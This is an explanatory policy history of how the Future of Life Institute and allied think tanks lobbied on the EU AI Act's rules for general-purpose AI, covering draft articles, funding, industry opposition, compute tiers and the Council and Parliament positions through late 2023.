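# How the Future of Life Institute and Allied Think Tanks Lobbied on the EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI

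## The law, the gap in it and the groups that lobbied

The Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's main law on AI. One of its chapters covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can do many tasks and which other businesses can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the usual example. The draft that the European Commission published in April 2021 had no such chapter. Over the next three years, several non-profit groups lobbied the EU to add one, require outside testing and create a strong central enforcer. The most prominent was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation that works on extreme risks from technology. The final Act contains much of what these groups wanted, but it is harder to tell how much of that they brought about, because other people wanted the same things and ChatGPT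 appeared during the negotiations.

### The 2021 draft

The Commission modelled its draft on EU product-safety law, which covers lifts and toys, among other things. Under that law, the company that develops a product and places it on the market, called the provider, is responsible for the product's safety in the use it is sold for. The duties in the draft therefore depended on an AI system's "intended purpose", which the Commission defined as the use the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

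The Commission wanted to ban a few purposes outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. A longer list counted as high-risk: ranking job applicants, marking exams, judging whether someone should get credit, and a range of uses in policing, border control and the courts. Before selling a system for one of these uses, a provider had to assess its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it worked, test its accuracy and security, and make sure a human could oversee it. For most of the list, providers could do the final check themselves. Only some systems, chiefly those for biometric identification or inside products such as medical devices, needed a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an accredited outside body. Providers of chatbots had to make sure users knew they were dealing with a machine, and most other AI carried no new duties.

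A large language model fits this scheme badly. When the draft came out, software developers could already build on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI did not sell it for any single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, so GPT-3 was not high-risk and OpenAI had almost no duties. If a recruitment firm built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-3, that firm, called a downstream company in the later debate, would be the provider of a high-risk system and would owe the full list of duties. It would have to vouch for training data it had never seen and for a model whose inner workings only OpenAI could examine.

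Enforcement followed the same product-safety pattern. The Commission left it to national authorities in each member state, with a European board to coordinate them.

### How the EU makes a law, and where outsiders come in

The Commission drafts the law. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each decide on their own amendments. Negotiators from both then agree on a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must each approve that text.

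Lobbyists can try to influence the text at every stage. The Commission takes written comments on its drafts. In Parliament, the people to persuade are the rapporteurs, who steer a bill through committee, their counterparts from other parties, and the advisers who draft the amendments. The rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In the Council, the people to persuade are the national ministries and the officials of the country holding the six-month presidency, who write the compromise texts. After adoption, the Commission writes guidelines and organises codes of practice.

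Commission drafts are often amended before they become law. During an online question session with FLI's staff in January 2022, a participant cited a study by Rauh (2019) of some 2,200 Commission proposals. On the participant's reading, proposals from the department that wrote the AI Act had a 40–55% chance of becoming law unchanged. If that is about right, the Act had a roughly even chance of being amended before taking into account any lobbying on it. The content of the amendments is therefore better evidence of influence than the fact that the draft was amended.

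The main dates are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission published its draft.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopted its position, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to GPAI systems too but, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) recounts, left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopted its position, with duties for "foundation models", then a near-synonym for GPAI models.
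- 9 December 2023: the trilogue negotiators reached a deal.
- 1 August 2024: the Act came into force. The Code of Practice for GPAI, a voluntary document on how providers can meet their duties, was still in the drafting stage when De La Feld (2025) reported on it the following April.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission published the finished Code.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on GPAI providers began to apply.
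- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposed changes to the Act, the "AI Omnibus", which EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026) attacked for rolling back transparency requirements. EDRi is a European network of digital-rights groups.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties began, with its AI Office as the supervisor.

### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Elon Musk funded its first AI safety grant programme soon afterwards. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Parts of the movement give great weight to preventing human extinction.

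A much larger gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values at $665.8 million. According to FLI's *Finances*, the gift came without conditions and part of it serves as an endowment. FLI also states there that it takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's AI company.

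FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that one donor provided 99% of its revenue, and that a $45.2 million grant from the Lightcone Foundation made up nearly all of that revenue. The Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the grant as an unrestricted donation. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. FLI also reports that it raised little from outside in 2025 and lived off endowment-like funds, so Lightcone probably now holds much of the Buterin money, though FLI does not say so.

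FLI came to Brussels in 2021. Mark Brakel, who joined that May, had been a Dutch diplomat in Iraq. His colleague Risto Uuk had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI and worked with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity. In January 2022 the two were still FLI's whole EU team and were advertising for a third member. Both stayed at FLI. Brakel was its director of policy by 2025, according to SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), and Uuk later became head of European policy and research, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

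In *AMA*, their January 2022 question session on a forum for effective altruists, Brakel and Uuk explained that they had picked the AI Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and might set the pattern for others. They dealt mainly with the EU institutions on the Act, though they had also been in touch with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other governments. They had published a position paper on the Act, sent the Commission comments on AI liability, written an opinion piece for the news site Euractiv on manipulative AI, and signed a joint statement by EDRi about discrimination and fairness. They thought the biggest bottleneck was that very few people worked on these questions. In the Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), another register entry, FLI said its aim for the Act was to regulate general-purpose AI models.

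FLI also runs a website about the Act and a newsletter every two weeks, which Uuk writes. The site's address is the name of the law and doesn't mention FLI. Both are useful public services, and anyone who had to follow the text through its many versions could do so there for free. They also help FLI, because an official or company lawyer who relies on Uuk for news of the Act already knows who he is when FLI asks for a meeting. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit, but it was surely an efficient way for a team of two or three to become known.

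Lobbying budgets are hard to compare like for like. In September 2021, the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, stopped requiring self-declared non-commercial groups to state their lobbying costs, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Companies still have to declare theirs. Meta spends €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, and Microsoft and Apple spend €7 million each, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Those figures date from after the fight over the Act. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* reports that Meta's spending grew by 135%, apparently since 2020, which would mean it spent a little over €4 million in the year before the draft.

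Companies also had better access to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not a neutral source, but FLI was still plainly outnumbered in Brussels, though it spent $46.2 million worldwide in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities.

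### The Future Society, CEPS and two smaller groups

FLI has funded The Future Society, a Boston-based non-profit that works on how governments and companies should control AI. LobbyFacts, a site that republishes EU register data, gives the group's 2023 budget as just under €2 million. The largest contributions came from DALHAP Investments (€750,000), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (€377,000) and FLI (€365,000, or about 18% of the budget). Because of this funding, the two groups were not fully independent of each other when they made the same demand in Brussels.

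Four people at The Future Society did EU lobbying work equivalent to two full-time jobs. LobbyFacts lists five meetings about the AI Act between the group and commissioners' advisers from October 2023 to June 2024. Three took place in October and November 2023, in the last weeks before the trilogue deal. Four of the five were with Werner Stengg, who handled the Act in the office of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager.

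The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a general policy institute in Brussels that has published on trade, banking, energy and foreign affairs since the 1980s. Its funding comes from research contracts, many of them with EU institutions, and from fees paid by corporate and other members. CEPS researchers worked on the study that supported the Commission's impact assessment of the 2021 draft. The institute at first preferred lighter, voluntary rules for GPAI.

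CEPS is not an AI safety group. In a January 2024 commentary, CEPS (2024) called longtermism, the view that shaping the far future should be policymakers' first priority, "a flawed philosophy", and was thankful that the AI Act does not mention human extinction. CEPS does meet with FLI, however, through a forum on AI cooperation that CEPS runs with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

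Two smaller organisations joined the later stages of the debate. Pour Demain is a Swiss non-profit think tank that works on AI policy in Bern and Brussels. CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, is a French non-profit in Paris that does research, teaching and policy work on AI safety.

### Politico's account and the argument over motives

In late 2022, a few months before the "pause letter" made FLI famous, Politico published an article on the institute's work in Brussels, which the Armenian news site NEWS.am summarized in detail. Politico credited FLI with influencing some of the most contested parts of the Act over the previous year, and reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. One of these parts was the ban on manipulative AI, which the Commission had limited to "subliminal" techniques. Brakel thought this left loopholes, and Tudorache was now pushing for a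 wider ban.

Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the centre-right member of Parliament Axel Voss, told Politico that FLI's people were pragmatic and competent in both law and technology. He thought they were a bit too worried about the technology at times but raised many good points. His opinion deserves more weight than most because he worked on the Act and had no obvious reason to flatter them.

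Politico's doubts were about the people behind FLI. Musk, its best-known patron, had just bought Twitter and was laying off much of its staff, which could make lawmakers wary of a group linked to him. FLI also had ties to effective altruism, and some people feared that FLI's interest in remote dangers would draw attention away from harms already happening.

FLI says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that donors have no say in its positions. The exception is Tallinn, who votes as one of five board members. Events since then fit this fairly well. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin, the largest donor, publicly distanced himself from FLI's politics in March 2026 and warned that big campaigns to regulate AI could backfire. Musk started an AI company in 2023 that has to obey the rules FLI asked for.

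FLI is blunter about effective altruism, saying that it is not affiliated with the movement or with longtermism. That may be true of formal affiliation, but it understates the overlap in 2022, when FLI had taken money from Open Philanthropy and was recruiting its Brussels staff on the movement's forum. FLI also described itself differently to different audiences. Brakel and Uuk told the forum's readers that their first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The blurb for Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* has the same sentence, but with "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence" in place of those words. Most lobbyists adjust their wording this way, and the second version is not false, but newsletter readers would not have learned from it what worried FLI most.

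The worry that attention to long-term risks distracts from present ones has lasted longest. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that "superintelligence" gets outsized attention while today's models already need governing. As the Commission's enforcement powers drew near, MLex raised the matter again with the headline *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*

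FLI now replies that it also works on present harms, including addiction and job losses. In 2022 its staff argued that near-term and future safety work could go "hand in hand", because a biased general-purpose model passes its bias on to every product built on it. This is a decent argument, and a lawmaker could accept it without believing anything about extinction. Benifei seems to have been such a lawmaker. Weeks after Parliament voted to regulate foundation models, he told Vanham (2023), in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*, that the law was about technology's role in everyday life.

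## The case for covering general-purpose AI, 2021 to mid-2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its first proposals to the Commission less than four months after the draft came out. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), it asked the Commission to make providers assess the risks of every use they intended and every misuse they could foresee, rather than sort systems by "a limited set of stated intended purposes". This was a very large demand, since the whole draft was based on stated purposes. According to a student summary, *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI's example was GPT-3, which had produced sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder.

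On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed the Act's first article on GPAI, under which selling or using a GPAI system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. This gave FLI a narrower provision to work on. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article as a clarification, because a model with no stated purpose already escaped the high-risk duties. A commenter on the EA Forum, in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, argued that the change weakened the Act but also gave lawmakers a place to put duties on GPAI without burdening all other low-risk AI.

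FLI took that route. In March 2022 it published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, which covered ten topics and opened with four draft articles on GPAI. In May it reissued the four articles, with a longer defence, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*.

### FLI's four draft articles

For the definition in Article 3, FLI copied the Slovenian wording, which described a system able to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. FLI added that the system must be able to have multiple intended and unintended purposes. It gave the example of two image-recognition systems, one that spots skin cancer and one that spots potholes. Each has a single purpose. A system that can do both has two, and a GPAI system has many more, including some that its developer never planned. FLI did not specify how many purposes a system needed to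 qualify.

Under Article 4a, providers would have to meet the draft Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". The softer wording made sense because a developer can hardly arrange human oversight for a product that someone else will design. Providers would also have to give customers safety information, keep checking for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The last idea comes from product-safety law, under which a chair maker, for example, must consider that people may stand on the chair. FLI accepted that nobody could foresee every misuse but thought developers were best placed to try.

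Article 4b required a third-party conformity assessment before sale, which was stricter than the self-checks the Commission planned for most high-risk systems. FLI claimed that an outside assessment would guarantee the systems were accurate, robust and able to withstand cyberattacks. This claim was too strong, because under FLI's own wording the assessors would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, which can be in order even if the model is inaccurate.

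Article 4c set out who counted as a provider. Under the Commission's draft, a company that changed a system's purpose or substantially modified it became the provider, and the original developer stopped being one. FLI wanted both companies to be responsible, but it drafted the article poorly. The last sentence made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", and those conditions included a change of purpose or a substantial modification. A developer could have used that sentence to argue that it was no longer the provider after such a change.

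### The argument for sharing responsibility

FLI's main argument was that a fault in a general-purpose model can spread to the products built on it. A single language model can underlie several hundred products, such as chatbots, translation tools and advertising software. If the model is biased against Muslims, the bias can appear in news articles, teaching materials and anything else people make with it. Under the 2021 draft, each downstream company with a high-risk product would have had to deal with the problem separately.

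Suppose 300 small firms build high-risk products on one model, and a proper bias test costs €50,000. If each firm has to run the whole test, they spend €15 million in total, much of it on finding the same fault 300 times. If the developer can do all the testing, the total cost is €50,000.

But the developer can't do all of the testing. A CV-ranking tool may treat Muslim applicants unfairly in ways that a test of the underlying model would miss, so the recruitment firm still has to test its own tool. If half of the testing depends on the product, the total cost is about €7.5 million. If nine-tenths does, the total is about €13.5 million and the saving is only a tenth. Much of the disagreement between FLI and its opponents depends on this fraction, which none of them estimated.

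Fixing a model matters at least as much as testing it. The developer can retrain the model and improve every product built on it at once. Many customers use the model only through an application programming interface (API), an online connection that lets them send data and get answers back without seeing the model itself. They can filter its answers or stop using it, but they usually can't fix it.

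FLI's conclusion therefore rests on several premises:

- The fault lies in the model and survives when a customer adapts it.
- The developer can find at least part of the fault before knowing what the products will be.
- Customers are worse placed to find or repair it.
- Contracts won't solve the problem without a law. If customers could simply insist on seeing test results, no new duty would be needed.
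- The duty is not so costly that developers withhold their models from Europe.

The premise about customers is the best supported. Engler and Renda rejected much of FLI's remedy, but they too found that API customers could not properly probe a model and that paying for each batch of data discouraged frequent testing. The premise about contracts is plausible, since a start-up has little bargaining power with a company the size of Google.

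The premise about foresight is weaker, and FLI's own evidence partly undermines it. FLI pointed out that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. That is a good reason to keep checking a model after release, but it also shows that GPT-3's developer did not know what it could do.

On cost, FLI borrowed an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI warned that leaving GPAI out of the Act could cut small firms off from the best systems, because they might be unable to make products built on those systems comply. FLI added that the developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies. This was a shrewd way to put the case to European lawmakers, who could help local start-ups while foreign companies paid for compliance. The May 2022 paper's examples of harm were bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told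 someone to kill themselves. It did not rely on the risk of human extinction.

### The case against FLI's version

On 13 May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency from Slovenia, replaced the exemption with duties for GPAI providers. Most of the opposition that year was to this text.

Engler and Renda's paper for CEPS is the most careful of the critiques. FLI helped pay for it, so CEPS was not simply an opponent, and the paper's disagreements with FLI are more credible. Engler, of the Brookings Institution, and Renda, of CEPS, described seven ways in which companies divide the work of building an AI system. For example, a contractor may build a system for a bank, or a firm may buy a general model and train it further on its own data. Engler and Renda wanted the law to place each duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for whoever can most effectively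 identify and reduce a risk. That is sometimes the developer and sometimes the customer, so they doubted that one rule could suit every case.

They also doubted that developers could assess models for uses they had not seen. Google DeepMind's Gato could perform 604 tasks, and assessing such a model separately for every foreseeable use might be impossible. They wanted lawmakers to warn downstream companies that using an assessed model did not make their own products compliant.

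Under their mostly soft alternative, GPAI providers would sign a voluntary code of conduct and explain how customers could use their models responsibly. The paper also included firmer options, such as requiring providers to state their models' intended uses or to work with downstream developers after sale. But a voluntary code fits badly with the paper's own findings. Engler and Renda thought it would usually be very difficult, and at times "functionally impossible", to build a compliant high-risk product through an API. They also thought that excluding GPAI might encourage companies to push their responsibilities onto customers, and a company with that incentive has little reason to sign a demanding code.

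Their case for exempting open-source models was stronger. When a developer publishes the whole model, customers can examine and retrain it, so the problem of access largely disappears. Anyone who used the model for a high-risk purpose would still have to meet all the duties. Under the exemption, 300 firms could still end up repeating the same test, but they could share their results.

Industry groups wanted the Act to exclude GPAI entirely. On 27 September 2022 BSA (2022), the trade association of business-software companies, released a joint statement with nine other associations. They objected that the proposals would impose "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. Their main argument was that the proposals departed from the Commission's approach, which based duties on risk and judged risk by use. Under that approach,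 a CV-ranking tool had to meet standards that a poetry generator did not. If the duties attached to the model instead, a developer whose customers only wrote poems would have the same duties as one whose customers screened job applicants.

This was a fair description of the French text. It covered GPAI systems that might become part of a high-risk product, and Engler and Renda agreed that this meant practically all of them. The objection fails, however, if a model carries some risks regardless of how people use it, as FLI and its allies maintained. It also doesn't rule out lighter duties for models than for high-risk products. The German AI Association's *Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2023) left room for that by asking for an exclusion, or at least for a rule that did not class all such models as high-risk.

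Smaller companies did not all side with BSA. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, opposed Big Tech's call for an exclusion and asked for balanced duties along the supply chain. FLI expected these firms to bear the cost, so their support is good evidence that the problem was real.

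### Other supporters of coverage

Digital-rights groups were FLI's most useful allies. In June 2022 Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote an opinion piece, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). Its example was a language model that Meta had just released to researchers. Meta admitted that the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, yet the planned law left the model's users responsible for safety.

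On 25 October 2022, ten organisations sent members of Parliament the *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). FLI and The Future Society signed it, but most of the other signatories were rights groups, including EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom. The ten wanted GPAI providers to meet all the high-risk requirements, without FLI's qualifier "fullest extent possible". Downstream companies would handle human oversight and tests for their particular use. The signatories did not ask for third-party assessment.

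FLI probably wrote much of the letter's first draft. The definition comes word for word from a paper by FLI staff and others that month, and a passage about several hundred products built on one model is nearly identical to one in FLI's May paper, with the same list of examples. The rights groups still had their own reasons to sign, and the letter closed with their aim of protecting people from manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems.

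The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, led a separate effort in April 2023. Its authors included Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of large language models, and it had more than 50 signatories, according to AI Now's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) agreed with FLI that developers should answer for faults in their models and that customers could not fix them all. But they were as concerned with how companies built the models as with what the models might do, and objected to scraping people's images without consent and to models that memorised phone numbers and medical documents.

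They also criticized a loophole in the Council's text that let a provider escape the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. They compared such exclusions to privacy notices, which few people read and which protect companies better than customers.

Other supporters rejected FLI's larger worries. AlgorithmWatch urged Germany and the EU to regulate GPAI but called talk of language models spelling doom a "red herring". FLI did not need to win that argument to get its article into the Act, and it may have helped that lawmakers heard the same demand from people who did not share FLI's reasons.

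### The trouble with defining GPAI

The supporters disagreed about how much the law should cover. By December 2022 the Council's definition included systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Gebru and colleagues praised its breadth because they wanted the Act to cover ordinary cloud services and statistical models that predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin thought the definition might cover even linear regression, a basic method for fitting a line to data. They cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were GPAI and 13% were unsure.

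Uuk and Gutierrez worked at FLI, and Tamkin at Stanford University. They compared four possible tests for GPAI by asking whether each was practical, worked for many kinds of AI and would last as the technology changed. They did not run any AI systems through the tests.

The simplest approach was to count tasks. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society had suggested a threshold of ten or more tasks from an official EU list, but no such list existed. One possible substitute, a collection of tests for language models, had 213 tasks. Another, an American database of occupations, had about 19,500 and counted "recommending" and "advising on" economic policies as separate tasks. The count would depend heavily on the list used, and someone would have to keep that list up to date.

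A performance test would exclude systems that could attempt many tasks but did them badly, such as a crude autocomplete tool asked to write a report. Regulators would have to agree on a passing score for each task, and a developer could stay below it by understating its system's abilities.

Adaptability is how easily a system learns a new task, for instance from a few examples. Uuk and colleagues described AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, in which players found prompts that gave them access to the model's other abilities. This case is awkward for a law based on intended purpose, because players found uses beyond the one the game's makers had in mind.

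The last test was emergence, the appearance of new abilities as a model grows. Emergence was a good sign that a system was general-purpose, but its absence proved little, and most of the evidence came from language models.

Uuk and colleagues recommended using all four together and treating a system as GPAI if it passed an agreed threshold on any of them. They did not propose the thresholds. The paper is a useful list of problems, but in June 2023, with Parliament about to vote, it did not give lawmakers a definition they could put into the Act.

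### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the credit for coverage

In March 2023 FLI published the pause letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. By the time TNW reported on it in April, more than 26,000 people had signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Twelve members of Parliament working on the Act, from the Greens to the conservative ECR group, replied on 17 April. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and colleagues, 2023), they promised "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to hold a summit on AI. They shared some of FLI's concerns, disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" and endorsed what they called the letter's core message, that AI needed significant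 political attention. This was a generous reading, since the letter demanded a pause, which they did not support. Tudorache was blunter in Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*, where he called the demand "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that politicians should take the issue seriously.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told China Daily (2023) that a key goal of the letter had been to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation. The letter did that, and it drew a public promise from the people writing Parliament's text. The idea of covering GPAI predated it, however. Both Parliament and the Council had already proposed provisions on GPAI by October 2022, according to a civil society letter from that month.

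ChatGPT came too late to explain the Council of the EU's decision on GPAI. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, more than six months after the French presidency proposed duties for GPAI providers. The Council adopted its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) six days after the release, so ministers had little time to rethink the text.

FLI's best claim to influence is in the months between the Slovenian exemption of November 2021 and the French reversal of May 2022. It published its draft articles in March 2022, and its staff had been in touch with the French government. The French text had several of the same duties, including accuracy, cybersecurity and registration in an EU database. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced that France was backing a "major FLI position". The timing fits, but other member states had also commented on the Slovenian article, ALLAI had argued against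 an exclusion, and Axel Voss had suggested a version of FLI's GPAI definition before FLI published its March paper. FLI probably helped to turn the exemption into a set of duties, but the reversal might well have happened without it.

Slovenia also deserves some credit, although its article did the opposite of what FLI wanted. The article made GPAI a separate category in the negotiations, and France could then attach the duties to that category.

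ChatGPT probably made more difference in Parliament. In April 2022 the rapporteurs' draft report had said that the Act should not explicitly exclude GPAI, but it proposed no special duties for providers. A year later they were promising a whole set of rules. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators, and Fox News reported that a key committee vote was delayed after a meeting about the disruption ChatGPT had caused. The twelve members said they had paused to reflect because the public now had access to powerful AI, and only then mentioned FLI's letter. Parliament would have had to negotiate over GPAI anyway, because the Council's text already covered it, but the daily news about ChatGPT gave it a much stronger reason to write detailed rules of its own.

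## How strict the duties and the enforcer should be

By the summer of 2023 the Council and Parliament both wanted the Act to cover GPAI, but their texts differed greatly in strictness. The Council wanted only some of the high-risk requirements to apply and left the details to a later act by the Commission. Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) that this avoided a clash between member states. Under the Council's text, providers would check their own compliance, and Article 4c exempted those who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, a loophole that Gebru and colleagues had criticized.

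Parliament's Article 28b placed duties on providers of foundation models, however their customers used the models. Providers had to identify and reduce the risks a model posed to people, the environment and democratic institutions, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models, which produce text or images, also had to disclose that the content came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament also wanted an EU-level AI Office that would hold regular talks with developers and report every year on foundation models.

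### What FLI asked for in July 2023

FLI wanted the Council's scope but stricter duties than Parliament's. Brakel and Uuk (2023) objected in *FLI Position Paper* that Parliament's definition covered only models that other companies build on, so a developer could avoid the duties by selling a finished chatbot and barring European firms from using the underlying model. They wanted one set of duties for all GPAI.

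Their most demanding proposal was to have outside auditors certify models before deployment. Auditors would test for possible use in weapons, unethical behaviour and other dangerous capabilities, and the developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose any that remained. FLI did not trust companies to judge their own products, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it and one fault can affect many sectors. Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged the need for independent audits before launch.

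This went further than FLI's 2022 draft, in which the assessors examined quality management and technical documentation. But FLI's proposed amendment still referred to those two things, and the tests appeared only in the justification underneath. If negotiators had copied the amendment into the Act, it would have required an audit of paperwork without the tests.

FLI also proposed "know your customer" checks, an idea from banking. A provider would record how each business customer planned to use and modify the system, and check regularly that this was still true. If the provider found a risk, it could ask the customer to change course or could cut off the customer's access. Customers would report dangerous events to the provider. FLI reasoned that a ban on harmful uses in a company's terms does little good if nobody checks. Microsoft had already proposed a version for sensitive areas, and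 OpenAI favoured such measures.

Brakel and Uuk expected the checks to be cheap because they would probably apply to "a select number of customers". But their draft clause had no such limit, and elsewhere in the paper they wrote that downstream applications would be "innumerable". The checks also made little sense for open-source models, which FLI's definition covered, because a developer cannot withdraw access to a model once it has published it for anyone to download.

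FLI opposed the Council's exemption, arguing that large companies would use it to leave the duties to their small customers. It also wanted the duties in the Act itself, because waiting for a later Commission act would delay them.

FLI wanted an independent EU agency to enforce these duties. It feared that national authorities would protect people unevenly and that the Act would become a "paper tiger". Developers would have to tell the agency when they planned to release systems still under development, and approved researchers would get access to the models. FLI based its demand for researcher access on the example of social media, where researchers still did not understand the effects of many basic algorithms years after companies had introduced them.

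### The Future Society's three tiers

On 27 September 2023 The Future Society proposed a way to make strict duties apply to fewer companies. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) divided the field into three tiers:

- **Generative AI systems**, with more than 400 providers, would have the fewest duties.
- **Type-I GPAI models**, with about 14 providers, would have more.
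- **Type-II GPAI models**, the most advanced, with about 10 providers, would have the full list.

Six companies were in both model tiers, so the blueprint covered about 18 model developers in all.

The tiers depended on generality, the range of things a model can do, which The Future Society thought predicted risk quite well. Nobody had a good way to measure generality, so the blueprint used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, until a better measure was found. Developers know this number and can predict it because computing is a major part of the cost.

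Although FLI funded The Future Society, the two groups differed here, because FLI had asked for the same duties for all GPAI. But FLI objected to a boundary that companies could avoid by changing how they sold a model, and they can't avoid a compute tier that way. Lawmakers could also use the blueprint to answer the complaint that regulating GPAI would burden hundreds of small European firms, since most of them would be in the lowest tier.

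### The case for lighter rules

Google criticized the tiers in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It wanted the Act to regulate GPAI only in high-risk uses, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. Its main technical argument was that compute does not measure risk. Of two developers using the same amount of compute, one might clean its data and test for safety while the other did neither. Better methods also let developers get the same performance from less compute, and small models such as Mistral 7B were already surprisingly good, so a fixed threshold would miss dangerous small models.

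Google was right that compute is a poor measure of risk. But the example of the two developers weakens The Future Society's proposal less than it seems to, because the proposal used compute to decide who had to meet the duties, not whose model was safe. Both developers would have to test their models, and the careful one would do better. The objection about small models is harder to answer, and it gets stronger as training methods improve.

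Google preferred to classify models by their performance on standard tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It admitted that such tests were not yet well established, and wanted the details worked out in voluntary codes. It also opposed mandatory testing by outsiders, but the comparison with cars undercuts that position, because a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model of car in Europe. Google's practical objections were better. There were no settled standards for outside testing and few qualified testers, and one tester might see the secrets of several competing companies.

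In November, a *Joint letter from European industry players* repeated some of Google's sentences. Both said that external testing before and after marketing, regardless of risk, "will result in an unworkable framework". The signatories may well have agreed with Google, but the shared wording makes their letter weak evidence that European companies had reached this view on their own.

A bigger threat to strict duties came from France, Germany and Italy, which backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish short descriptions of their models, called model cards. There would be no penalties at first, as Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).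 The three governments argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", in a passage quoted by TechInformed. Their position was close to Google's, and to the voluntary code that Engler and Renda had suggested for CEPS in 2022.

France, whose Council presidency had written duties for GPAI providers eighteen months earlier, had changed sides. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes much of the change to Mistral AI, a French start-up whose head of EU relations, Cédric O, was a former minister close to President Macron. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha pressed its government in the same direction. Both start-ups were European, which weakened FLI's argument that foreign firms would bear the cost.

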